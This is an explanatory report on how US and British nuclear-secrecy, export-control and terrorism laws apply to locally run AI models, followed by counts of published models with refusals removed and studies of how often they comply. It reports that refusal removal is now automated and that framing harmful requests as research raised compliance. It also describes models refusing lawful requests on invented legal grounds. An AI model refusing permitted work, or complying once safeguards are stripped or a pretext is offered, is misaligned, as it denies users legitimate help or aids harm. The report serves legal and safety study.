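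Experts supported both sides. Bethe, whose own article the government had censored in 1950, sided with the government and swore that the concepts in Morland's manuscript did not appear in the public literature. One of the defence's experts used an article by Bethe as a source. Warren considered appointing a panel of independent experts, but decided that this would only add more opinions.

He accepted the government's account of the facts. The article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, he wrote, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and many skilled people. But the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He gave an example of an idea that seems elementary in hindsight but was easy to miss. In the 1930s, French physicists working on chain reactions overlooked that neutrons from one fission could cause many more, and about a year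 passed before anyone noticed.

Warren also thought that the skill needed to combine public facts counted against the magazine. He mentioned G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. This showed that an expert could learn things from public material that others would miss. But it also suggests that a foreign weapons programme could do what Morland had done, since its physicists would be more skilled than a freelance journalist. Warren replied that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, so the information could not be that easy to obtain. This is not very convincing, because the industry required to build the bomb, which he had pointed out himself, would explain the small number just as well.

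He was plainly uncomfortable with the case. Before ruling, he offered both sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media figures and a lawyer or retired judge, and warned that he would grant an injunction if either refused. He then issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication of the disputed passages until a full trial. As far as he knew, it was the first order of its kind in American history. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would do serious but repairable damage to press freedom, while wrongly ruling for it could contribute to a nuclear war.

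The case never reached a full trial. While it was on appeal, essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, and the government dropped its lawsuit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeals on 1 October. The magazine ran the article that November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

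As a result, no appellate court decided whether Warren was right. Parker considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for classification cases, while Zhang and Henderson note that it is not binding. These views are compatible, since other judges may find a trial court's reasoning persuasive without having to follow it. Quist's history, which runs to the early 2000s, mentions no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

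### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. *The Progressive* accepted that press freedom has limits, but argued that the government could not stop a magazine from publishing an article in peacetime based on a guess about what another country might do with it.

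A further objection to born secret is that it can cover a private citizen's own reasoning, whereas ordinary classification protects information that the government produced or controls. A careful author who has read every public rule may still not know whether a new calculation is lawful to publish, because the published lists describe broad areas and the detailed classification guides go only to people who need them for their work.

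The government argues that a working weapon design is equally dangerous whether it comes from a government laboratory or a public library. The doctrine also rests on the assumption that some new nuclear information needs protection immediately, because a discovery could spread before an official decided whether to restrict it.

Warren also drew on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. He extended this exception to the hydrogen bomb, reasoning that a nuclear war might begin without warning. The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond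 embarrassment, and Congress had passed no specific statute against publishing them. He also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy.

The breadth of the offence depends largely on how strictly a court applies the requirement that a publisher have "reason to believe" the data will cause harm. If the government must prove what a particular author could have foreseen, the offence is fairly narrow. Zhang and Henderson think Warren more or less assumed the requirement was met once he had decided that the data were dangerous. On that reading, the requirement gives a publisher very little protection.

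The facts leave some room for a narrower reading. Officials had told the editors in early March that publication would help other countries develop hydrogen bombs, so the editors could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. An author who had received no warning and had relied only on published physics would have a better defence. But Warren also wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act because the likely harm was so great, and if he was right, abolishing born secret would not have prevented the injunction.

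### Unclassified help for foreign nuclear programmes

Export controls may still restrict information that is not Restricted Data. These rules require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information reach foreign persons or countries. The main export control on nuclear know-how is Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 810).

Part 810 covers unclassified technology and assistance. According to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2011), people under US jurisdiction need the Energy Secretary's authorisation if they take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. The department has approved some activities in advance, while others require a specific authorisation. The aim is to allow trade in civilian nuclear technology without helping anyone build weapons.

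The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists heavy water production and the reprocessing of spent fuel among the activities the rules cover. The rules also cover technology for developing, making or using equipment specially designed for these activities. A wilful violation of the section of the Act on which Part 810 is based carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the person intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

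But under the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 810 does not apply to "publicly available information, publicly available technology, or the results of fundamental research". An American professor can explain a published reactor textbook to students overseas without authorisation. Advising a foreign company on how to run its reprocessing plant using unpublished methods may well require it.

Part 810 does not apply to information that is already public, but a published nuclear secret may still be Restricted Data. Building an article from public sources was not a complete defence for *The Progressive*.

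### How Britain draws the line

Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 covers narrower subjects. Section 79 makes it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. Recklessness in English law generally means recognising a risk and unreasonably taking it. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Section 80 lets the government make regulations prohibiting the disclosure of information about uranium enrichment, with the same maximum sentence.

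These sections contain no equivalent of the American phrase "all data", so a British lecturer does not need a declassification decision to explain how a reactor produces energy. Under section 47 of the Act, someone who helps another person make a nuclear weapon can face life in prison if they know, or have reason to believe, that their actions will have that effect. Providing information could count as help, whether or not it was secret.

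Section 79 also covers how a civilian power station is guarded, which the definition of Restricted Data largely leaves out. In 1980, Congress separately allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, to control these details as "Safeguards Information". The information is unclassified, but disclosing it without authorisation is unlawful if this could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

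## Do these laws limit what a local model will answer?

These laws limit what people may do with a local model's answers, and perhaps which models they may publish, but not what the model writes. When a user types a question, the program uses the model's weights to calculate a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It doesn't look up statutes, establish where the user lives or check whether the Department of Energy has declassified something.

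A model may still reply that it can't answer because the information is "restricted by law". It learned to write this in training, because developers reward models for refusing certain requests and the data contains many documents in which people decline to answer for legal reasons. The claim may be true, but the model could also make it about a declassified fact in an old textbook. An unrestricted model would probably omit it, and the user's legal position would be the same.

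*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight leading models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Some models refused curtly, while others explained which rules the request would break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave explanations most often, at a rate of 80 per cent. But these requests were blatant, since targeting civilians is illegal whoever asks about it and wherever they are. Under most laws on technical information, legality depends on who is asking or where they are.

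Legal language can also trigger refusals that have no legal basis. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models running on an organisation's own machines refused more when the prompt placed them in a legal context. The context was criminal law, where judges and defence lawyers have to discuss crimes, so it should have made the models less likely to refuse.

### Who could be liable

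If an unrestricted local model wrote a paragraph of genuine Restricted Data (nuclear information that US law keeps secret unless the government has declassified it), the model itself could not commit an offence. The possible offenders would be the developer who trained it, the person who removed its refusals, the website that hosts the altered file, and the user.

| Party | Communicates the data? | Receives the data? | Knowledge and intent |
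|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Arguably, by publishing the weights | Not from the user's session | May know of a general risk, but rarely of a particular secret |
| Person who removed the refusals | Arguably, by publishing the altered copy | Only if they ask the model for it | Knows that the model will answer more, but perhaps not what it knows |
| Website that hosts the file | Passes on the file | Holds the file | Usually knows little about what the model can produce |
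| User | Only by sharing the answer | Yes | Knows what they asked for; intent varies |

A user who gets Restricted Data from a model on their own laptop has not communicated it, because communicating it means passing it to another person. Someone who asks out of curiosity, reads the answer and deletes it has probably not committed the offence of acquiring it either, because they have no harmful intent. Posting the answer online would count as communicating it, though a prosecutor would still have to prove the required state of mind.

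The user may also be unable to tell whether the paragraph is correct, because models invent technical details and people with access to the real secrets are not allowed to confirm the details. An invented design is unlikely to count as a secret, but a user who thought it was genuine and sent it to a foreign government might be guilty of an attempted crime.

The developer took no part in the conversation. It published the weights, perhaps a year earlier, and the model gave its answer on a computer the developer knew nothing about. If the developer communicated anything, it did so when it published the weights, so its liability depends on whether the weights themselves contain the secret.

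Removing refusals doesn't add any nuclear knowledge to a model, so the person who did it has only republished what the developer had already made public. A prosecutor could argue that this person knew the model would now answer weapons questions, but people who remove refusals usually remove them for every subject at once and know no more than the developer about whether the model contains secrets. Someone who also trained the model on weapons documents would be in a much worse legal position, because they chose the material.

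The website that hosts the model files is even less likely to be liable, unless someone has told it what a particular file can do. A company that runs the model on its own servers is more likely to be liable, because it sends every answer to the customer and may keep records that show what it knew.

Other offences don't depend on secrecy. Under the U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, anyone who knowingly gives material support to the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" can face 20 years in prison. Material support can include training and expert advice. A user who passed a local model's answers to such a programme could therefore be guilty even if all the information was already public.

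### Could the weights themselves be secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the born-secret doctrine could apply to a model's weights from the moment training encoded Restricted Data in them. Their argument has five premises:

1. The definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter, so it covers information whoever or whatever produces it.
2. A new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, as the government argued in the *Progressive* case.
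3. Weights contain a piece of information if the public can retrieve it from them.
4. Nobody can reliably stop an open-weight model from revealing what it contains.
5. A developer who publishes such weights has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States.

The premise about the developer's beliefs matters only for criminal liability. The others determine whether the weights are secret at all.

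The statute supports the point about subject matter fairly well. Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government then classified his work. They expect models to become more likely to cross the same line as their ability approaches that of a physics student, a level today's leading models passed long ago. But the Energy Department must publish a notice when it classifies a private party's information, and even a vague notice could reveal which file to download.

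The premise about combining public facts rests on the *Progressive* injunction alone, which does not bind other courts.

It is harder to say what it means for weights to "contain" a secret. A censor can remove a page from a document, but the same weights in a model help produce answers on many subjects. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. Somebody would then have to identify those weights, and it is difficult to find the weights behind even simple facts about cities.

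A model may also have learned nothing secret in training but work out the answer when asked, much as Phillips did. Nobody would have called what he knew before his project Restricted Data. If the comparison holds, the model's answer may be secret, but its weights are no more secret than a good physics library. Zhang and Henderson leave some room for this view. They treat systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research as a separate case, and consider it an open question when such a synthesis becomes classified. Still, if one plain question reliably produced the secret, it would be just as useful to a foreign weapons programme whether the model had stored it or derived it, and a judge might also see no difference.

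Zhang and Henderson reason that if safeguards could prevent a model from revealing the information, only its outputs might be secret, not the model itself. They use this to distinguish closed models, which a provider can filter, from open-weight ones. Oddly, two identical model files would then have a different legal status depending on the software around them. Zhang and Henderson also describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous", so some closed models might themselves be secret too.

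Zhang and Henderson cite the companies' own warnings as evidence of what developers have reason to believe. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A court that read the requirement as loosely as the judge did in *Progressive* might consider this enough. That would be a poor rule, because a warning about models in general doesn't show what a particular file contains, and companies would learn not to publish their concerns. Developers also can't easily check a model for secrets, since they lack the classified information they would need to test it. A company that ignored a specific warning from the Energy Department would have much less of an excuse.

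Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably covers text that people use a model to create, but not the model's weights. In their reading of *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, the appeals court treated code that only instructs a machine as something other than speech. That case isn't binding, and the question remains unsettled. By their reasoning, the government would find it harder to restrict AI research than weights. They consider classifying research a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

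Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers at what point a model raises these questions and how to test for it. They add that officials could already subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. But they end by doubting whether limits on information are the right tool. They suggest that if an ordinary person can reconstruct nuclear secrets with a model, governments should perhaps concentrate on the stages after someone has the information.

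### Export controls on model outputs

Export controls cover far more technology than the Atomic Energy Act does. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* examines two sets of American rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence technology, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses.

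Both can apply to text written by a model because they define controlled information by what it is for. Under ITAR, technical data is information necessary to design, produce or operate a defence article, whether an engineer or a program wrote it. This is sensible, since a missile guidance schematic is as useful to a foreign army from a model as from a stolen file.

The Law Reform Institute, the group behind the article, tested whether AI models would produce technical data controlled under ITAR. It worked with an expert who had assessed for the State Department whether particular items fell under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data.

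The test showed only that this can happen, not how often it happens or how much a model knows. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, for fear of providing a roadmap, so outsiders can't easily check the expert's judgement. The word "probably" also matters, because the government had not ruled on any of the answers.

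ITAR exempts information in the "public domain" and the EAR exempts information that is "published". Models learn from public text, so many of their answers will qualify, but Just Security gives several reasons why some won't. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources, or extrapolate beyond them. ITAR also recognises only certain routes into the public domain, such as bookshops, libraries and university research of a kind that is ordinarily published, so a fact from an obscure website may not count. And an answer doesn't become public just because anyone can use the model, since the model writes it for one person.

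The argument about combining facts is plausible, but it could be applied too broadly. A student's summary of five published papers is also a text that appears in none of them, and the exemptions would protect very little if they excluded every summary. The argument is stronger when the model supplies a missing step. Part 810, the export control on unclassified nuclear know-how, raises the same problem because its exemption for publicly available information may not cover an answer that nobody has published.

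There must also be an exporter, which under the EAR is roughly the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending. When a user in China gets controlled data from an American chatbot, the user is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that built and runs the model. Civil penalties don't require fault, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

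Just Security draws this conclusion only for closed models, and its reasoning is difficult to extend to open-weight ones. If an American runs a local model at home and nobody else sees the answer, nothing has left the country and no foreigner has received anything. If the user is in China, the weights crossed the border when somebody downloaded them, but the answer was generated on a computer there, and nobody in the United States sent it or could have stopped it. The clearest exporter is an American user who forwards the answer abroad.

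Transferring information that isn't on any control list can still require a licence. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the Commerce Department can notify a company that it needs a licence for a planned transfer because of who will receive the information or how they might use it, such as to develop a missile. Officials can do this only if they know about the transfer, which is much less likely when the technology is a paragraph on someone's laptop.

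### Laws on dangerous instructions

Some laws apply to instructions even if the information is neither secret nor export-controlled. In the United States, the main one is section 842(p) of Title 18. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it bans teaching or distributing information on how to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

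That requirement excludes most of the people involved with a local model. A developer who publishes weights ordinarily doesn't know what any one downloader is planning, and knowing that some users may be dangerous is not the same as knowing that a particular person is. A user who asks a question is not distributing anything. But someone who asks a local model for instructions for a friend they know is planning an attack fits the statute well once they pass on the answer.

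British law can apply much earlier. *Terrorism Act 2000, Section 58* (2000) makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A person can be guilty without intending to commit or help with terrorism, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. Reasonable excuses include journalism, academic research, and having had no reason to believe that the document contained such information.

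Reading an answer from a local model doesn't involve the internet, so the 2019 rule on viewing does not seem to apply. But many chat programs save conversations automatically, and a saved conversation is a record. A British user could therefore commit the offence alone by asking for terrorist instructions and keeping the answer, while an American who did the same would not break section 842(p).

The question of what weights contain also matters for section 58. If a file that can produce such instructions is itself a "record containing information" of this kind, many people in Britain with a capable local model may need an excuse for having it. The wording doesn't clearly settle this, but a court would probably resist that reading, and someone who had never asked the model about such things could say they had no reason to suspect what was in it.

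### Material made or kept at home

American courts give unusual protection to what people read in private. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films that officers had found in his home. A state, it wrote, "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch. Georgia argued that such films might lead to crime. The Court replied that a state could no more ban possession of them for this reason than it could ban possession of chemistry books because a reader might distil illegal spirits.

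The chemistry book in *Stanley* is much like a local model's explanation of nuclear physics. But in a footnote, the Court declined to give an opinion on laws against possessing other kinds of material. It cited an espionage statute on material that could be used to injure the United States, and said there might be compelling reasons to override the right to possess such material. *Stanley* is therefore a good argument against punishing someone for possessing ordinary technical information, but a weak defense for someone who knowingly keeps Restricted Data.

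The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) applies *Stanley* to a model on a private computer. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg installed an image model on his laptop, used it to make obscene images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court upheld that dismissal in August 2026.

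The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), shows that the judges reached this result reluctantly. The government argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real material and make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), and the appeals court considered itself bound by that decision. Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should give more guidance because AI images have become so realistic. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called in November for the Court to clarify the law.

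Under the appeals court's reasoning, downloading a model doesn't by itself remove the protection for what a person keeps at home. The government argued that because Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet, his case was about interstate commerce as well as his home. The court was not persuaded, noting that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

The production charge remains, however, and the appeal did not decide whether it is constitutional. Someone who generates an image with a model produces and possesses it at the same moment, so the law might protect keeping the file but punish creating it. Courts treat images of real children differently. The Supreme Court has held that states may punish people for possessing those images, even at home, because making them harms a child.

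### Could a model refuse only what is illegal?

In response to complaints about over-refusal, a developer might try to train a model to refuse only illegal requests. Such a model would be more permissive than most chatbots today, because much of what they decline to explain is lawful. But it would lack some of the facts it needs to tell whether a request is illegal.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that an AI system could work out which country's law applies by using live location data, information about the user and legal agreements, together with a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's rules. A hosted service could do some of this, but the user of a local model controls the clock, the network connection and everything in the prompt, and can claim to be a Canadian professor. Even if the system identified the right country, the law would sometimes give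 it incomplete guidance.

Intent is harder to establish than location. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests whether models help with unlawful plans. The scoring instructions describe each request as illicit from the start, and an answer can lose its safety point for giving any information that might help. This is reasonable in a test, because the researchers know what each imaginary user wants, but a real user with the same plan can leave that plan out of the question.

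A model can also err by treating every apparent rule as binding. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help evading rules that may not deserve obedience, for example because the authority is illegitimate or there is a compelling reason for an exception. According to its subtitle, models refuse to help users evade "unjust, absurd, and illegitimate rules". Laws contain exceptions too, such as the reasonable excuse in section 58, and a model that refused on the basis of the general rule would wrongly turn away the journalist whom the exception protects.

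Even perfect knowledge of export-control law would not be enough for a model to predict whether its answer will lead to an illegal export. Suppose two American engineers in Ohio ask the same local model the same question about a radar component, and both get the same unpublished, controlled technical data. The engineer who only reads it has exported nothing. If the other shares it, the legal outcome can depend on who receives it. The table adapts Just Security's examples of this.

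| What the engineer does with the page | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Reads it alone | No export |
| Sends it to a Canadian citizen in Canada | May need no licence |
| Shows it to a South African colleague in Ohio | May need a licence, as a "deemed export" to a foreign national inside the United States |
| Sends it to a Russian citizen in Russia | May be prohibited entirely |

Neither engineer decided what to do with the page until after the model had written it. There was no difference between them when they asked, so no training could have taught the model to refuse one and help the other. It could refuse both, but a model that refused every request about items on the control lists would be useless for much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing. Just Security describes the same dilemma for companies with hosted models, and notes that a human expert can need hours to decide whether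 one piece of information is controlled.

### How anyone would find out

All of these laws depend on someone noticing, and with a local model no provider sees the conversation or can report it.

The images in *Anderegg* came from a model on a private laptop, but the police learned of them through Instagram, not through the model. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported a direct message containing suspicious images to a national child-protection centre. In the same message history, the sender had told a minor how he made them. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched his home and computer.

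A search like that can recover saved conversations from a local model, but investigators first need grounds for a warrant. If a person only asks questions and tells nobody, those grounds have to come from something else they do, such as buying materials or contacting an accomplice.

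## How many unrestricted models are there, and how often do they comply?

Researchers have counted between about 3,500 and about 12,000 published unrestricted models, depending on what counts as a separate model. They can count them because most unrestricted models are on one large hosting site that anyone can search. Researchers have also downloaded samples and tested them with harmful requests that an ordinary chatbot would refuse, and the models answered most of these requests. Nobody can count the conversations that people have with local models on their own computers.

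### Three ways to count

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the hosting site for names, tags and descriptions suggesting that somebody had weakened a model's refusals. By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files, sometimes in several versions) from 1,303 accounts. The site had over two million models at the time, so these made up less than 0.5% of the total.

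A keyword search misses altered models whose names contain none of the search terms. It can also pick up unaltered models, since one of the terms was "role-play".

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original models from copies. The security firm searched the period from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30 per cent as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original unrestricted models and 8,164 compressed copies. No human checked the sorting, so the firm doesn't know how often GPT-5 was wrong.

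Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader definition that includes models never trained to refuse, such as some base models straight from pre-training. They mapped which models and training datasets came from which others, then used a program that identified 11,598 of 17,104 models as unrestricted based on these links.

| Source | What it counts | End of data | Number |
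|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that appear to hold models with weakened refusals | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original unrestricted models | March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of unrestricted models | March 2026 | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | Unrestricted models, including those never trained to refuse | July 2025 | 11,598 |

### Growth

The number of unrestricted models has grown quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months to October 2025, and about 338 a month after that. Michigan Public reports that the hosting site listed over 6,000 altered models of one type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

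Sokhansanj, whose data end in September 2025, saw the growth slowing and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models for people to modify. The slowdown didn't last, because that autumn new software automated the removal of refusals. Removing them is now cheap and easy, and the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could do it to all 21 leading open-weight models they tested.

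The number of accounts publishing original unrestricted models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 after the new software appeared, though most accounts have published only one model. Publishers build on whichever models are popular. About 57 per cent of the repositories that 10a Labs found derive from Western models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones, but Chinese models have accounted for close to half of new repositories since the spring of 2025.

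### Why takedowns rarely remove a model

Most of the copies exist to make models easier to run. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each cuts this to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, but may make the model a little less accurate.

Most people who make these copies don't remove refusals themselves. 10a Labs found that only 24 per cent of the accounts producing originals also published compressed copies. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. One account's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest have about two each.

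If the hosting site removes an original unrestricted model, copies under other accounts stay up and still work. Lin and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the unrestricted models in their count had also spread to other hosting platforms. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can upload it again, and even if every copy disappeared, someone could make a new unrestricted version by altering the developer's own model.

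Removing the accounts that make copies would have more effect, because three of them produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of the three, which had published 936, has since disappeared from the hosting site along with its models. According to 10a Labs, downstream copies persist elsewhere. Whatever the law requires, a hosting site can make unrestricted models harder to find, but it can't remove copies held elsewhere.

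### Repositories are not users

The models in Sokhansanj's count had about 43 million recorded downloads in total. For comparison, a single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38 million. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. The hosting site doesn't publish how many separate people download a model.

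A few models account for much of the use. The average model in the count by Lin and colleagues had 15,461 downloads, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most popular had about 85 million, nearly half the total. Although the count includes many models, 92 per cent of them had no more than 10,000 downloads each. Some of the most popular models are ordinary releases whose developers never trained them to refuse much.

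10a Labs tried to gauge actual use more closely by looking for published software that runs on unrestricted models. It found 1,643 such applications on a large code-sharing site and classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This category covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The firm classed the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

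With only these two labels, no application could count as harmless. Yet about 16 per cent of the applications process documents, which most people would probably consider harmless. Another 16 per cent are cybersecurity tools, which both defenders and attackers use. The 25 per cent is a share of published programs, not users, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the people with unrestricted models are criminals. It may also miss some malicious programs, because people who write malware for a living have little reason to publish their code.

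About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This rise began before the jump in new models, and 10a Labs links it to how easily programmers could install existing models. Thirty per cent of the applications use a single family of models, which one popular installation service offers by default. Publishing many more obscure models might therefore have little effect on which models people use.

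### Testing how often the models comply

The compliance rate is the share of test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Sokhansanj measured it for 20 modified models and, for comparison, five unmodified ones. The 50 prompts covered subjects such as fraud, prejudice, political disinformation and evading European or Chinese regulations. GPT-5 classified the responses, and partial answers counted as compliance. In a check of 300 responses, all but about one of GPT-5's classifications matched the human verdict on whether the model had complied.

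The unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0 per cent. 10a Labs quotes an earlier version of the study, which gave 74.1 per cent for the modified models. In both versions, the modified models complied about four times as often as the unmodified ones.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 20 modified models' compliance rates had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a similar sample would probably average between 75 and 85 per cent. There were only five unmodified models. One complied with 39 per cent of requests, and the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

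Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family rather than sampling at random. The smallest model tested had about 14 billion weights, while the most common size among the 8,608 repositories was about 8 billion. Compliance had no clear connection with size within the sample, so smaller models may well comply about as often, but the study didn't test them.

The overall compliance rate also combines prompts of very different seriousness. Some asked for political writing that Chinese rules forbid but that would be lawful in most democracies, so an 80 per cent compliance rate does not mean that a model gave dangerous help 80 per cent of the time. But when the prompts asked for plainly harmful instructions, the unmodified models almost never complied, while the modified ones complied more than 75 per cent of the time.

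Removing refusals doesn't always remove them completely. Leaving aside errors and nonsense, the modified models still declined about one request in six.

Lin and colleagues got similar results using a cruder method. They gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 unrestricted models and 22 ordinary ones, and counted a response as compliance if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. The unrestricted models complied 69 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 23 per cent. A rambling response with no useful content could count as compliance under this method, and one that apologised before giving full instructions could count as a refusal.

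### The terrorism pilot

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet. The non-profit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests based on real terrorist activity. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway.

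Two of the 27 models were unrestricted, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, each of these two answered only about 90 requests, and the other 25 refused outright about 61 per cent of the time.

When the testers presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful aim, the compliance rate across models with their refusals intact rose from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content was the same. A person who is willing to lie can therefore get a good deal of help without an unrestricted model. With an unrestricted model, they don't need to lie, and no provider is there to notice repeated attempts.

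In the pilot, the testers also ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, and graded how much each model added. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of the responses gave usable help beyond what a search would easily find. Since 43 per cent of the responses were not outright refusals, roughly a quarter of those must have given no such help.

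This comparison is more informative than a compliance rate, but it still measures only what models write. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be terrorists can already find bomb-making information online fairly easily. Adam Hadley, who runs the non-profit, conceded that a determined person will eventually find most of it, but said that models make the search faster and easier. Researchers need evidence from real incidents and controlled trials to find out whether that matters in practice.

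Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a deliberately conservative floor, because each request was a single question in English with no follow-up. It is probably right that the models would comply more often with persistent users. But the pilot covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and compliance rates for the others could be higher or lower. Even among the kinds it tested, the models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of firearms.

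### An answer can be wrong

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers, so a model whose answers are all false can still score 100 per cent. Sokhansanj argues that people can remove refusals without giving up capability, partly because only 2.6 per cent of the modified models' responses were nonsense and 0.6 per cent were errors. But GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and it would have counted a fluent answer with incorrect chemistry as a success.

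The difference can be large in nuclear engineering. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ordinary models on 1,239 harmless questions based on a textbook, such as whether alpha and beta decay both produce a continuous range of energies. (They don't, because alpha particles come out at fixed energies.) A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 15 per cent of the right value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

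| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions | Short answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (open-weight) | 38 | 3 | 52 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B (open-weight) | 72 | 47 | 49 | 62 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 80 | 72 | 81 | 79 |

The two small models are about the size that people most often strip of refusals and run at home. Mistral 7B got about 97 per cent of the numerical questions wrong. The test was a little unfair, because the instructions asked for a number with no working, and the model's score of below 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format. Both small models are also fairly old, and newer ones of the same size may do better. The larger open-weight model did as well as the closed one, so wrong answers are much less of a concern for users with better hardware.

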